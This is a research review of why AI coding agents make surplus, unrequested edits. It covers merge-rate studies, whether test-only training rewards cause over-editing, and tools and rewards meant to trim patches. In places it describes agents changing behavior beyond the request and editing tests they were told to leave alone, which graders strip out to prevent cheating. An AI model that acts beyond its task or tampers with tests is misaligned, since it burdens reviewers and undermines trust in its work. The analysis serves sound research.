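Another way to look for the effect of surplus edits is to compare the sizes of merged and unmerged pull requests, including those closed without comment. Ehsani and colleagues compared 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger, with a Cliff's delta of 0.17 for changed lines and 0.10 for changed files. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random item from one group is larger than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it is smaller. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.17 means that a random unmerged pull request would have more changed lines than a random merged one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if size made no difference.

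The researchers also write that each additional changed line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but their model implies a far smaller effect, about 0.3% for every thousand lines. Each additional failed check lowers the odds by about 15%.

Larger changes do seem less likely to be merged. Farrag reports that Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *The Dose Makes the Agent*, found this for every agent they studied. But size is a poor measure of unrequested edits, since a large pull request may contain only what the task required.

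Agents don't consistently make broader changes than people. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories and found a median of three changed files for both, though agents changed more lines and touched slightly more top-level folders. Watanabe and colleagues found a median of two files for both groups, but agents' pull requests added 48 lines, compared with 24 for people's.

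Agent-made pull requests in that study also more often had several purposes (39.9% compared with 12.2%). The most common combination was a new feature with tests, so many of these additions may have been welcome, and the developer may have asked for all of them.

#### Other explanations for the link

Task difficulty could explain part of the link between patch size and rejection, even if reviewers didn't care about size. Hard tasks tend to need more code, and agents are more likely to get them wrong. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

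OpenAI Codex wrote 75% of the merged pull requests in that dataset but only 40% of the unmerged ones. The agents' merge rates differ greatly even for the same type of task. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports merge rates for bug fixes of 81.6% for Codex, 42.4% for GitHub Copilot and 42.9% for Devin. If Codex also writes smaller pull requests than the other agents, merged ones will be smaller on average, whatever reviewers think of size. However, Destefanis and colleagues saw the same relation between size and merging within each agent, which is evidence against this explanation.

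A merge conflict occurs when two changes affect the same code and someone has to decide how to combine them. *AgenticFlict* (2026) finds that larger pull requests by agents have more conflicts, so a project might leave a large change unmerged because it was too much trouble to combine with other work. But conflicts can't explain the differences in merge rate between agents. Russo notes that, of the five agents in the same data, Codex has both the highest conflict rate and the highest merge rate.

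An agent's pull request may look like an outside contribution even when a maintainer ran the agent. Russo found that project owners or members launched at least 43.8% of agents' pull requests and wrote 27.8% of human ones. These maintainers can often merge the result themselves. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study in which a single developer reviewed, fixed and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of pull requests.

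A maintainer who launched the agent knows what the request was and may forgive extra changes or remove them before anyone else sees them. Reviewers read a stranger's pull request more skeptically. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that characteristics of the submitter were the most important group of factors in whether a pull request was merged, for both agents and people.

Many merges also happen too quickly for careful review. In Russo's data, 57.7% of merged pull requests by agents were merged within six minutes of opening. Only 39.7% of all pull requests by agents got a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and some of those accounts were bots. A merge is therefore weak evidence that anybody examined the extra edits and found them acceptable.

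### How much rejection comes from excess

Roughly one in twenty to one in eight of the rejections with a known reason are for size, excess or needless complexity. Faulty code accounted for 28% and 40% in the two studies that recorded failed checks, so wrong fixes appear to cause several times as many rejections as excess does. This comparison leaves out patches closed without a stated reason and any surplus edits that caused a failed check, so the true share for excess could be well above one in eight.

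Surplus edits probably matter more among patches that have passed the tests, because testing has already removed many of the wrong fixes. But METR's maintainers still rejected some of those patches for not solving the problem, and "poor quality" is too broad a category to serve as an estimate of surplus edits.

Newer agents also still leave out work that the user asked for. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 tasks from a company's existing software. The reference solutions changed a median of 1,465 lines. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully completed only six tasks. Across the eight main models, unfinished code and parts that weren't connected to the rest of the program accounted for 72% of the lost points. The scoring doesn't deduct points for extra edits, so it doesn't show how many there were, but the missing work would concern a reviewer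 more than a few unneeded lines.

Rejection rates are therefore a poor measure of the burden of surplus edits. The annotators' choices suggest that this burden is mostly extra reading, and the timeout fix shows how a reviewer can do that reading without rejecting anything.

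## Do outcome rewards cause these habits?

Some researchers blame over-editing on the way developers train models. *PreciseCoder* (2026), which presents a method of training models to debug, calls rewards based only on unit tests the "root cause" of the faults it studies. The full argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on whether the tests pass.
2. Among patches that pass, training therefore puts no pressure on the model to write small or tidy ones.
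3. Extra checks and rewrites sometimes raise the chance of passing, so training favors them.
4. The habit stays with the model when people use it.

An experiment on single functions supports much of this argument, but the evidence from whole repositories is mixed. Some models also made oversized edits before this kind of training became common.

### What training reports say about rewards

*Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on a coding model, describes reinforcement learning with a reward based only on outcomes. A patch earned 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the developers added no reward for format or process. *PreciseCoder* describes rewards like this as common at leading AI companies.

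Other rewards have more levels but still depend on tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a usable patch earns 0.1 if it fails one chosen test, 0.2 if it passes that test, and much more if it also passes the full set. An agent that edits tests it was told to leave alone earns nothing.

Some systems discard or ignore untidy changes when scoring. The training setup in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) removes edits to test files, test settings and packaging from the patch before grading it. This stops the agent from cheating by changing the tests, but it also prevents a leftover test file from lowering the score. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tries to predict an agent's final reward during the run. Its instructions for writing scoring criteria exclude formatting and scratch scripts as reasons to prefer one attempt over another, unless they create a risk to the program's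 behavior.

But other developers do reward tidiness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists a reward called "Debug Artifact Cleanup", which encourages the model to delete reproduction scripts, logs and cache files when it finishes. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company rewards coding style and penalizes bad habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor also watches for new behaviors during training and occasionally adds rewards to deal with them.

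The claim that only tests count is therefore true of only some models. None of these reports covers any of the 18 models that Goel and colleagues studied, so they don't show how developers rewarded those models. The extra rewards suggest that some developers didn't expect tests alone to produce tidy work, but they don't show that rewarding models for passing tests made the work untidy.

### Why ignoring size is not enough

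The second premise holds because GRPO gives all passing attempts at a task the same adjusted score, or advantage, whatever the size of their patches. If every attempt passes, that advantage is zero.

Training reinforces every unnecessary edit in a passing patch, but it also discourages the same kind of edit in a failing one. Suppose four of eight attempts rename a variable, and three attempts pass both among those four and among the other four. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +0.577 and each failing one about −1.732. The advantages of the four attempts that rename the variable add up to 3 × 0.577 − 1.732 = 0, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages renaming.

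A reward that ignores size can therefore leave an existing habit in place, or let it drift by chance. To make edits grow steadily, something about larger edits has to go along with passing. The following invented numbers illustrate this for 16 attempts at one task:

| Type of fix | Passed | Failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 6 | 2 | +0.13 |
| Narrow | 5 | 3 | −0.13 |

Here 11 of the 16 attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Training makes broad fixes a little more likely, and this effect can add up over many updates. If the two rows were swapped, training would favor narrow fixes just as strongly. The argument therefore depends on whether a model passes more often when it edits more.

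### Whether broader edits pass more often

Outcome rewards could plausibly cause these habits. An agent can't see the task tests, so adding an extra check may help it pass them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that some tests require more than the task description does. If training tasks have the same fault, a model that follows the description exactly will sometimes fail, and guessing at further requirements may help it pass.

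Such guesses are often reasonable. Many of the blocks that Goel and colleagues counted as unneeded matched the developer's behavior, so more thorough tests might have required them.

But the Java patches that contained refactoring were less likely to compile, which suggests that every extra edit is another chance to break something. A reward based only on tests can therefore discourage broad edits when the project has good tests.

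Models that repair more small functions tend to make fewer unnecessary changes to them. Zhu and colleagues tested models in 50 settings, counting each reasoning level of a model separately. The average excess edit distance was below 0.08 in the four settings where a model repaired at least 90% of the functions, and above 0.26 in the seven where it repaired fewer than 75%.

That comparison is between models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model edited less. Zhu and colleagues also asked each model to keep as much of the original code as possible, which reduced the extra edits and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. If extra edits usually helped, the pass rate should have fallen. But the request may also have hinted that most of the code was correct, which would make the bug easier to find.

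These results come from models that had already finished training. A weaker model early in training may be bad at finding a bug but good at rewriting the whole function, so a rewrite could be the safer choice for that model.

### More capable systems and repeated revision

Luo and colleagues compared 28 systems and found that those that repeatedly revised a patch wrote patches that were on average 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% for systems that didn't revise. The difference between typical patches was smaller. A randomly chosen patch from a revising system would be larger than one from a non-revising system only about 60% of the time. The highest-ranked systems also wrote larger patches than the lowest-ranked ones.

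Luo and colleagues conclude that the features that make systems more capable also make their patches larger. This fits the idea that broad edits help agents pass, but it is a correlation across systems that differ in many other ways. For example, systems that gave the model context organized by the structure of the code had an average excess of 73%, compared with 300% for those that showed it fixed-size windows of text. The patch sizes also include leftover tests and scripts, which some systems produced far more often than others.

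Repeated revision can also make patches larger without reinforcement learning. An agent whose fix fails may add a second fix without removing the first, and a harness can put any model through this cycle. The link between revision and patch size is therefore weak evidence about training. The 2025 DeepSWE model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote somewhat smaller patches than the median system, relative to the project developers' patches.

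The step-by-step tracing by Goel and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Only about 10% of the code blocks came from revising a fix. These were unneeded somewhat more often than code from the original fix:

| Models | Unneeded share of code from the original fix | Unneeded share of code from revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 19% | 26% |
| GPT | 21% | 24% |
| Gemini Flash | 41% | 50% |

Revision therefore seems to add some surplus code, but it produces too little code overall to explain most of it. The differences between model families are larger than those between original fixes and revisions.

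More capable models wrote more unneeded code on the DeepSWE benchmark, but not on SWE-bench Verified. If training models to pass tests regularly rewarded surplus code, one might expect the same pattern on both benchmarks. But resolve rate is a poor measure of how much outcome training a model has had, so the lack of a pattern on SWE-bench Verified doesn't rule out an effect.

### A training run that made repairs larger

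The most direct test of the argument is to measure the same model before and after training on an outcome reward. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B. It used GRPO, with a reward for correctness alone, to train the models to repair code in either Python or Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits.

The models got better at fixing bugs, but their edits also grew. The number of changed lines divided by the length of the original program eventually rose above 0.6.

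In their results, the share of passing repairs that were no larger than the known repair fell for both models. For the 7B model, it fell from about 70% to 53% in Python and from 64% to 12% in Verilog. For the 3B model, it fell from 63% to 43% in Python and from 74% to 39% in Verilog. Zhu and colleagues likewise got working but bulky repairs when they rewarded another model for correctness alone.

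The before-and-after comparison is the strongest evidence that an outcome reward can cause over-editing, because it follows the same models through a known change in training. It is less clear why the edits grew. When Ke and colleagues added a penalty for large edits, the models passed about as often as they did with the correctness-only reward, and sometimes more often. So the larger edits weren't needed to improve pass rates.

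Rewriting may have been an easy way for the models to improve. They had a description of what each program should do, so they could ignore the damaged code and solve the problem from scratch. This was practical for the Python training problems, which were short exercises from the programming site LeetCode. An agent can't rewrite a whole repository this way, so the effect could be much weaker there.

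The experiment also shows that outcome training isn't the only cause. Before this training began, about 30% of the 7B model's passing Python repairs were already larger than necessary, although the model's developers had done earlier training of their own.

Ke and colleagues also found this problem in an older model, GPT-4. OpenAI first released it in 2023, before most of the test-based training recipes that *PreciseCoder* cites. About 38% of its passing Python repairs and 97% of its passing Verilog repairs were larger than the known repair. The Verilog figure may partly reflect reformatting, because the measure compares whole lines.

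Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had an average excess edit distance of 0.213 when Zhu and colleagues tested it on their damaged functions. The average for the main group of mostly newer models was 0.195, although the prompts differed slightly. Outcome rewards may have made over-editing worse in some models, but they don't seem to be necessary for it.

### Whether the habit stays with the model

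In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, a habit learned in training carried over to another language. They trained a model only on Python repairs and then tested it on Verilog. The share of its passing Verilog repairs that were as small as the known repair fell from 64% to 22%, and its overall pass rate fell from 57% to 49%.

The amount of unneeded code also changes little when the same model runs in a different harness. Goel and colleagues compared six GPT models in Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI on the DeepSWE benchmark, using only tasks that a model had solved in both harnesses. The average share of needed blocks was 0.794 in Copilot CLI and 0.787 in Codex CLI. For Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, the share was 0.909 in Copilot CLI and 0.911 in VS Code's agent mode.

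These results support the premise that the habit stays with the model when the harness changes. They don't show which part of training produced it, because a habit learned by imitating examples would also persist. Instructions can still weaken the habit, as the request to preserve the original code did.

### Other possible causes

#### Imitation of human code

Models learn from large amounts of code that people wrote. Judged by the task tests, developers' patches contain about as much unneeded code as agents' patches, so a model that only learned to imitate developers could produce as much of it as these agents do.

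Imitation of developers' patches explains some results less well. Agents fairly often changed behavior that the developer's fix for the same problem had left alone. Imitating bug fixes also seems unlikely to make a model add 60 lines to fix a one-line bug. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models behave as if asked for robust code, when the task is to recover the original. Training on complete functions written from scratch could encourage this, but their experiments didn't test that explanation.

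#### Training on agents' own runs

Developers also train models on agents' successful runs. If a run contains an unnecessary check, the model learns to write such checks too. *Kimi-Dev* describes a related technique in which the developers put recent successful attempts back into the training data when progress began to slow.

Zhu and colleagues showed that training examples can strongly affect the size of a model's edits. After they fine-tuned a model on minimal repairs, its passing repairs were about as small as the known ones, but it repaired far fewer of the unfamiliar kinds of bugs. Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded blocks from agents' runs before using the runs for fine-tuning, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

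This explanation overlaps with the one based on outcome rewards. Developers often use tests to decide which runs count as successful, so even a developer who never uses reinforcement learning may select training examples without regard to their tidiness.

#### Preference for code that looks thorough

Companies also train models on ratings from people or other models, and these ratings may favor answers with more checks and explanations. There is little direct evidence that this causes over-editing. Annotators in the study by Zhu and colleagues preferred smaller edits, but they were judging changes to existing code. Someone who sees only the finished code might choose differently.

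#### Unfamiliar code and the harness

A model may also rewrite code because it would have written it differently. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) found that models make more and larger edits to another model's code than to their own. A reward that ignores the size of an edit doesn't by itself explain that difference. Most code in an existing repository comes from someone else, so agents could show the same tendency in ordinary work.

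The harness probably explains many of the extra files. Cursor's account of its cloud agents suggests that it also explains some of the tidying of nearby code. It explains extra code within a fix less well, because the share of unneeded code barely changes between harnesses.

Goel and colleagues decided before their main experiments that they would look for causes in training if less than 15% of the unneeded edits came from debugging. The share was that low only for code, and they based their recommendation to change training on it. But that figure can't distinguish the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation or any other part of training.

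### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would start with one model before reinforcement learning and measure how many unneeded and unrequested changes it makes in repositories. Researchers would then make four copies and train them on the same tasks:

- One copy would receive a reward based only on tests.
- One would receive the same reward minus a penalty for large edits.
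- One would learn by imitating the original model's successful runs.
- One would learn from those same runs after researchers had removed the unneeded changes.

All four models would then work on new tasks in the same harness. If the starting model already over-edited and the tests-only copy over-edited no more than it did, earlier training would be the cause. If only the tests-only copy got worse, that would be strong evidence that the outcome reward was the cause. If the copy that imitated the original runs also got worse, but the one that imitated the cleaned runs didn't, the original runs would be part of the cause.

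Researchers should also record how often broad and narrow attempts at the same task pass during training. This would show whether broad edits pass more often, which the argument depends on. Testing the effect of human code would cost much more, because researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models trained on different collections of commits.

Ke and colleagues have run the comparison between the first two copies, but only on single functions. No one seems to have published a version with agents working in whole repositories.

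## Instructions to keep changes small, and clean-up after the agent finishes

Most people who use a coding agent can't retrain the model, but they can tell it to keep its changes small, and they can trim the patch afterwards. Instructions take almost no effort to add and work well on single functions, but there is little good evidence of how well they work in whole repositories. Trimming can remove much of the surplus code, but it also breaks some working fixes.

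### One clause in the request

Zhu and colleagues gave each model the same damaged functions under two prompts. Both prompts asked the model what was wrong and told it to fix and complete the function. The only difference was that the second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

Across 50 model settings, the clause cut the average excess edit distance by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and lowered added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. Excess edit distance fell in every setting. The share of functions repaired on the first attempt rose from 81.5% to 83.7% overall, with increases in 40 of the settings.

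Some models responded much more than others:

| Model | Excess without the clause | Excess with it | Repaired without the clause | Repaired with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| o4-mini | 0.344 | 0.165 | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025) | 0.304 | 0.296 | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.5, more reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 82.0% | 78.2% |
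| Claude Opus 4.7, less reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |

The clause doesn't make up for the differences between models. GPT-5.5 with the clause still had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

The researchers also tried other wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
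| None | 79.0% | 0.123 | 0.32 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 | 0.25 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 | 0.09 |
| Write the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Stay within a budget of three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 | 0.06 |

More specific instructions reduced the excess further. The pass rates differ by at most nine functions out of 400, so they don't show which wording is best for correctness.

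A three-line limit suits this benchmark because no known repair touches more than two lines. In a real project, nobody knows the right limit beforehand, and an agent that obeys too low a limit will leave work unfinished. Keeping the original code is also always good advice for these functions, since each needs only one small repair, but some real issues can't be fixed without restructuring.

### Systems with and without a minimality prompt

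Luo and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict this. They sorted their 28 leaderboard systems by whether the system's instructions ask for small patches, and compared the average patch sizes with the developers':

| Instruction to keep patches small | Excess in lines added plus deleted | Excess in lines added minus deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | +208.83% | +168.05% |
| Implicit | +49.65% | +9.56% |
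| None | +191.39% | +194.09% |

Systems explicitly told to keep changes small wrote patches about as large as those from systems without that instruction. Luo and colleagues conclude that how a system produces a repair matters far more than the wording of its prompt.

But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction. Zhu and colleagues changed only one clause, while the 28 systems differ in their models, tools and number of revisions. A system's builders may also add an instruction to keep changes small because their agent writes large patches. Suppose an agent's patches are 400% larger than the developers', and the instruction brings that down to 250%. The agent would still look worse than one that was always at 150% without the instruction, even though the instruction removed more than a third of its excess. Luo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causes.

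The two studies also measure different kinds of excess. The leaderboard figures include test files and leftover scripts. An instruction to preserve existing code doesn't cover deleting new scripts, so it could make the fix itself smaller but hardly change the size of the whole patch.

An instruction to keep changes small may also lose influence over a long run, though neither study tested this. The models in Zhu and colleagues' study read the clause and then wrote a single answer, while an agent may read an instruction at the start and then run dozens of commands.

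A better experiment would run one agent on the same repository tasks with and without the instruction. Goel and colleagues planned a similar one. They predicted that a preservation instruction would cut unneeded edits written as part of the fix by at least 20%, and leftover debugging edits by less than 10%. They postponed the experiment because they had found so little leftover debugging code. That is a weak reason not to test this instruction, since they expected it to work mainly on the fix, where most of the unneeded code comes from.

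The single-function experiment provides better evidence of causation, so the clause is worth including when a task calls for a local fix. How much it helps in a repository is unknown.

### Project rule files

Users who don't want to repeat an instruction can put it in a rule file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the project's top folder. The harness gives the file to the model with each task. These files typically describe the project, its tools and its conventions, and more than 60,000 public repositories have one.

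*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether rule files help agents solve tasks. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with two GPT-5 models, and Qwen Code with a smaller Qwen model. They worked on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written rule files.

Compared with working without a file, files generated by a model lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% to 23%.

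Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents generally follow the instructions in rule files, which leads them to explore and test more. They recommend including only what the agent needs and can't find in the project's README, such as unusual conventions. A rule about patch size or summary documents would fit that advice.

It is less clear that such a rule would work. Solving more tasks and making smaller patches are different goals, and an agent that tests more might also leave more tests in the patch. Users reported that rules against summary documents sometimes failed, for example when the model wrote the summaries as plain text files instead of Markdown.

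Those reports don't necessarily conflict with the finding that agents follow rule files, because users whose rules work have little reason to post about them. The user who got text files may also have written too narrow a rule. A rule against creating any file the task doesn't need would cover both formats, but no one seems to have run a controlled test of one.

### Deleting blocks from a finished patch

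Clean-up after the run doesn't depend on whether the agent followed instructions. The simplest kind deletes unneeded blocks from the patch, which requires a way to identify them.

Delta debugging is a systematic way to remove unneeded changes from a patch if there is a check to run. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described it in 2002 as a way to shrink an input that makes a program fail. Applied to a patch, it removes groups of changed blocks and reruns the tests. It leaves a group out if the tests still pass; otherwise it restores the group and tries smaller ones.

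On the four-block parse_date patch, the method might first remove the type check and the log line together. The test passes, so both stay out. The method then removes the fix, sees the test fail, and restores the fix. Finally, it removes the new variable name and the test passes, which leaves only the fix after three test runs.

On a large patch, this can take many test runs, and Luo and colleagues consider it too expensive to use on a large scale. A user also doesn't have the hidden task tests that researchers use to decide which blocks are needed. Goel and colleagues therefore tried three ways to clean up patches without them, all on SWE-bench Verified:

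- **Stopping early** keeps the patch as it was when the agent's own tests first passed.
- **A self-audit** shows the model its finished diff and asks it to justify each block and drop those it can't justify.
- **Pruning** reverts one block at a time and leaves it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still pass.

In the table, precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed. Both use the stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes behavior in the same way as the developer patch. Each method covers a different set of patches.

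| | Stopping early | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3,031 | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks before clean-up | 7,419 | 13,729 | 5,060 |
| Code blocks removed | 150 (2.0%) | 1,238 (9.0%) | 863 (17.1%) |
| Precision | not reported | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall | not reported | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still solve the task | 97.3% | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Stopping an agent when the tests first pass avoids little unneeded code, because the agent has already written most of it by then. Agents often continue after that point, but mostly to edit tests and documentation or make changes they later undo. Among the patches that changed and still solved the task, only 208 of 2,939 had later edits that changed the final source code.

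The self-audit is the safest way to remove a useful amount of code. Models dropped 40.5% of the blocks that changed behavior the developer had left alone, but only 14.7% of the untested blocks that matched the developer's behavior and 2.6% of the blocks needed to pass the task's tests. So models can recognize some of their own unrequested changes when asked, but they miss most of them.

Pruning finds nearly twice as large a share of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code it deletes is needed. It is also riskier than it looks from the 89.1%, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code block, which the method never removes. The roughly 270 broken patches must therefore be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed.

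It also often can't run. Of the 6,724 patches Goel and colleagues started with, 3,777 had no separate test command that they could extract from the agent's run, and most of the other excluded patches had tests that didn't pass reliably when rerun.

#### Why pruning deletes behavior that people want

Pruning keeps a block only if a visible test fails without it. The existing tests predate the change, so they usually don't check the new behavior, and the agent's own tests check only what it thought to test.

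Suppose the developer's version of parse_date returns None for empty text and for text that contains only spaces. The agent writes a block for each case but tests only the empty text. The visible tests all pass without the block for spaces, so pruning deletes it. If a hidden test checks for spaces, the patch now fails. If no test does, the task still counts as solved, but users lose a behavior the developer wanted.

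Tests can also prevent pruning from removing unneeded code. If the agent adds an unrequested date format and a test for it, removing the format makes that test fail, so the format stays. In a simulation covering all 6,724 patches, the agents' own tests prevented the removal of 617 of the 2,717 unneeded blocks (22.7%).

Removing only the blocks that both the self-audit and pruning selected gave a precision of 67.7%, and 98.3% of the patches still worked. But this found only 27.1% of the unneeded code, less than the self-audit alone. Goel and colleagues recommend building pruning into harnesses. Given pruning's precision, showing a reviewer the blocks it selects would be safer than deleting them automatically.

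### A small model that rewrites finished patches

Deleting whole blocks can't simplify code within a block. In one example from Luo and colleagues, an agent handled four security settings with four nearly identical if-statements. Their refiner, RECAP, replaced these with a loop that did the same thing.

RECAP works on a finished patch in four steps:

1. A script collects the issue text, the relevant code and the patch.
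2. A filter decides whether to send the patch to the refiner.
3. The refiner, a language model trained for this job, writes a shorter patch as pieces of code to find and their replacements.
4. A program applies the replacements and produces an ordinary diff.

#### Training the refiner

The main version uses Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues first trained it by supervised fine-tuning on 4,718 examples from three sources:

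- 1,227 pairs of correct solutions to small programming problems, where one solution keeps more of the original code.
- 533 commits that mix a bug fix with other work, each paired with the fix alone.
- 2,958 examples from SWE-bench's training tasks, which don't overlap with its test tasks.

For the third source, GPT-5.2 selected developer patches that were already concise and wrote bulky versions of them by adding needless helper functions, rewriting whole functions, or explaining the fix in comments. It also wrote ten patches from scratch for each task, and the researchers kept the largest. In 328 of the examples, the input and the target were the same concise patch, to teach the refiner to leave good patches alone.

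This training stage taught the model to shorten patches, but the model often cut too much. The four systems in the evaluation originally solved an average of 325 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After a model with only this training refined their patches, the average was 276, lower than the 293 for the same model with no special training. Adding direct preference optimization raised the average to 332.

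Luo and colleagues say the second stage taught the model restraint by showing it examples of cutting too much. But they also describe the rejected patches in the training pairs as larger than the developer patches, so it isn't clear why this stage helped.

#### Three modes

In the unconditional mode, RECAP refines every patch. In the judge-guided mode, another model first reviews each patch, and RECAP refines only those that seem wrong or that seem bulky but safe to shorten. In the test-guided mode, RECAP refines every patch but returns the original if the new version fails the tests.

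The table shows the number of tasks solved, out of 500, and the average size of the patches relative to the developers':

| System | Original | Unconditional | Judge-guided | Test-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254, +18% | 258, −10% | 265, −8% | 280, −8% |
| SWE-agent | 333, +691% | 357, +25% | 355, +32% | 375, +52% |
| Moatless | 354, +133% | 350, +5% | 348, +10% | 378, +14% |
| OpenHands | 359, +127% | 363, −3% | 365, +5% | 382, +15% |
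| Average size | +242.14% | +4.24% | +9.76% | +18.55% |

Luo and colleagues' summary combines the best results of two modes. The reduction to +4.24% comes from the unconditional mode, while the gain of up to 42 solved tasks comes from the test-guided mode, which produced larger patches. SWE-agent also accounts for much of the reduction, because the other three systems started at an average of about +93%.

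The test-guided mode uses the benchmark's own tests, which a user wouldn't have. In effect, each task gets two attempts and RECAP keeps one that passes, so the mode can't turn a solved task into a failed one. For the same reason, its gains don't show how well it would work with weaker tests.

The unconditional mode is closer to everyday use. Across the four systems, it broke 93 of 1,300 working patches (7%) and fixed 121 failing ones. RECAP receives both the issue and the code, so it can make a second attempt at the fix as well as tidy the patch. The underlying model may also have memorized some of the benchmark's answers.

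Smaller patches aren't always better for reviewers. On average, the refined patches added about 40% fewer net lines than the developers' patches. Since SWE-bench's developer patches leave out tests, a model trained to reproduce them may learn to delete useful tests along with the clutter. The training rules also treat comments that explain the fix as excess, although some projects want them.

Special training seems to help. When Luo and colleagues gave the same material to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt to shorten the patch, the average excess fell to about 18%, but each system lost 29 to 44 solved tasks. Atomizer, a tool that separates commits with several purposes, lost 160 to 217 because it often dropped code that the fix needed. Two methods trained to make small repairs to single functions also lost tasks on every system.

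The self-audit broke 1.8% of working patches, while RECAP broke 7% in its unconditional mode and 6% in its judge-guided mode. The audit's rate may be lower because deleting a block adds no new code that could contain mistakes. But the audit involved newer models and different patches, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### Repairing or removing refactoring

RefUntangle, the tool by Tian and colleagues, deals only with refactoring in Java patches. RefactoringMiner first lists the refactorings in a patch. A language model then labels each one as necessary or unnecessary for the issue, and as unsafe if it leaves the code inconsistent. RefUntangle keeps the refactorings that are necessary and safe, marks necessary but unsafe ones for repair, and marks all unnecessary ones for removal. The model writes the new patch in a second request.

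In one task for Gson, a Java library for JSON data, an agent had to make the code respect a setting for empty values. It added the right parameter and logic, but also overwrote the top of the file with an unrelated test class, so the code didn't compile. RefUntangle removed the test class and kept the fix, and the new patch compiled and passed all the tests.

Tian and colleagues tested RefUntangle with two models:

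| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches refined | 476 | 370 | |
| Compiled before | 19.75% | 18.92% | 19.34% |
| Compiled after | 29.62% | 47.03% | 38.33% |
| Newly solved issues | 6 (1.26%) | 16 (4.32%) | 2.79% |
| Patches that stopped compiling | 6 | 6 | |

The share of patches that compile roughly doubled on average, but most of the improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and few of the patches solved the issue.

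The researchers excluded patches that had already solved their issue, so the results don't show whether RefUntangle can tidy a working patch without breaking it, which is what a reviewer would mostly need. The researchers also compared the refined patches only with the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have fixed many of the same compilation errors if asked only to repair the patch, without first judging the refactorings.

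## Rewards that penalize large edits

A clean-up tool has to run on every patch, and it sometimes breaks a working one. Developers who train a model can instead try to teach it not to make unrequested edits, by rewarding it for smaller edits as well as for passing tests. On single functions, this makes edits much smaller and usually reduces the number of correct repairs only slightly. There is less evidence for whole repositories, where the smallest patch that passes the tests may not be the one a maintainer wants.

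### Similarity to the developer patch

One early reward for repository work compared the text of patches instead of running tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to fix issues from real GitHub projects. Running tests for so many projects is expensive, and many have no ready environment to run them in. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned a score from 0 to 1 based on how similar its patch was to the developer's.

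The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two patches. Suppose the developer patch has 100 characters, and the model submits the same 100 plus 300 more. The extra edits lower the reward from 1 to 200/500 = 0.4. But a correct fix written differently can also score low, while a copy of the developer patch with one wrong operator scores nearly 1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage equivalent solutions. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the average reward stayed near zero because the model almost never reproduced a developer patch.

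The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, using 500 candidate patches per task and tests to choose among them. With a single attempt and the right files provided, it solved 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. These scores don't measure patch size, so they don't show whether the reward reduced over-editing.

In early experiments, the model learned to edit every file in the prompt because the training prompts contained only files that the developers had changed. To correct this, Wei and colleagues added relevant files that the developers had not changed.

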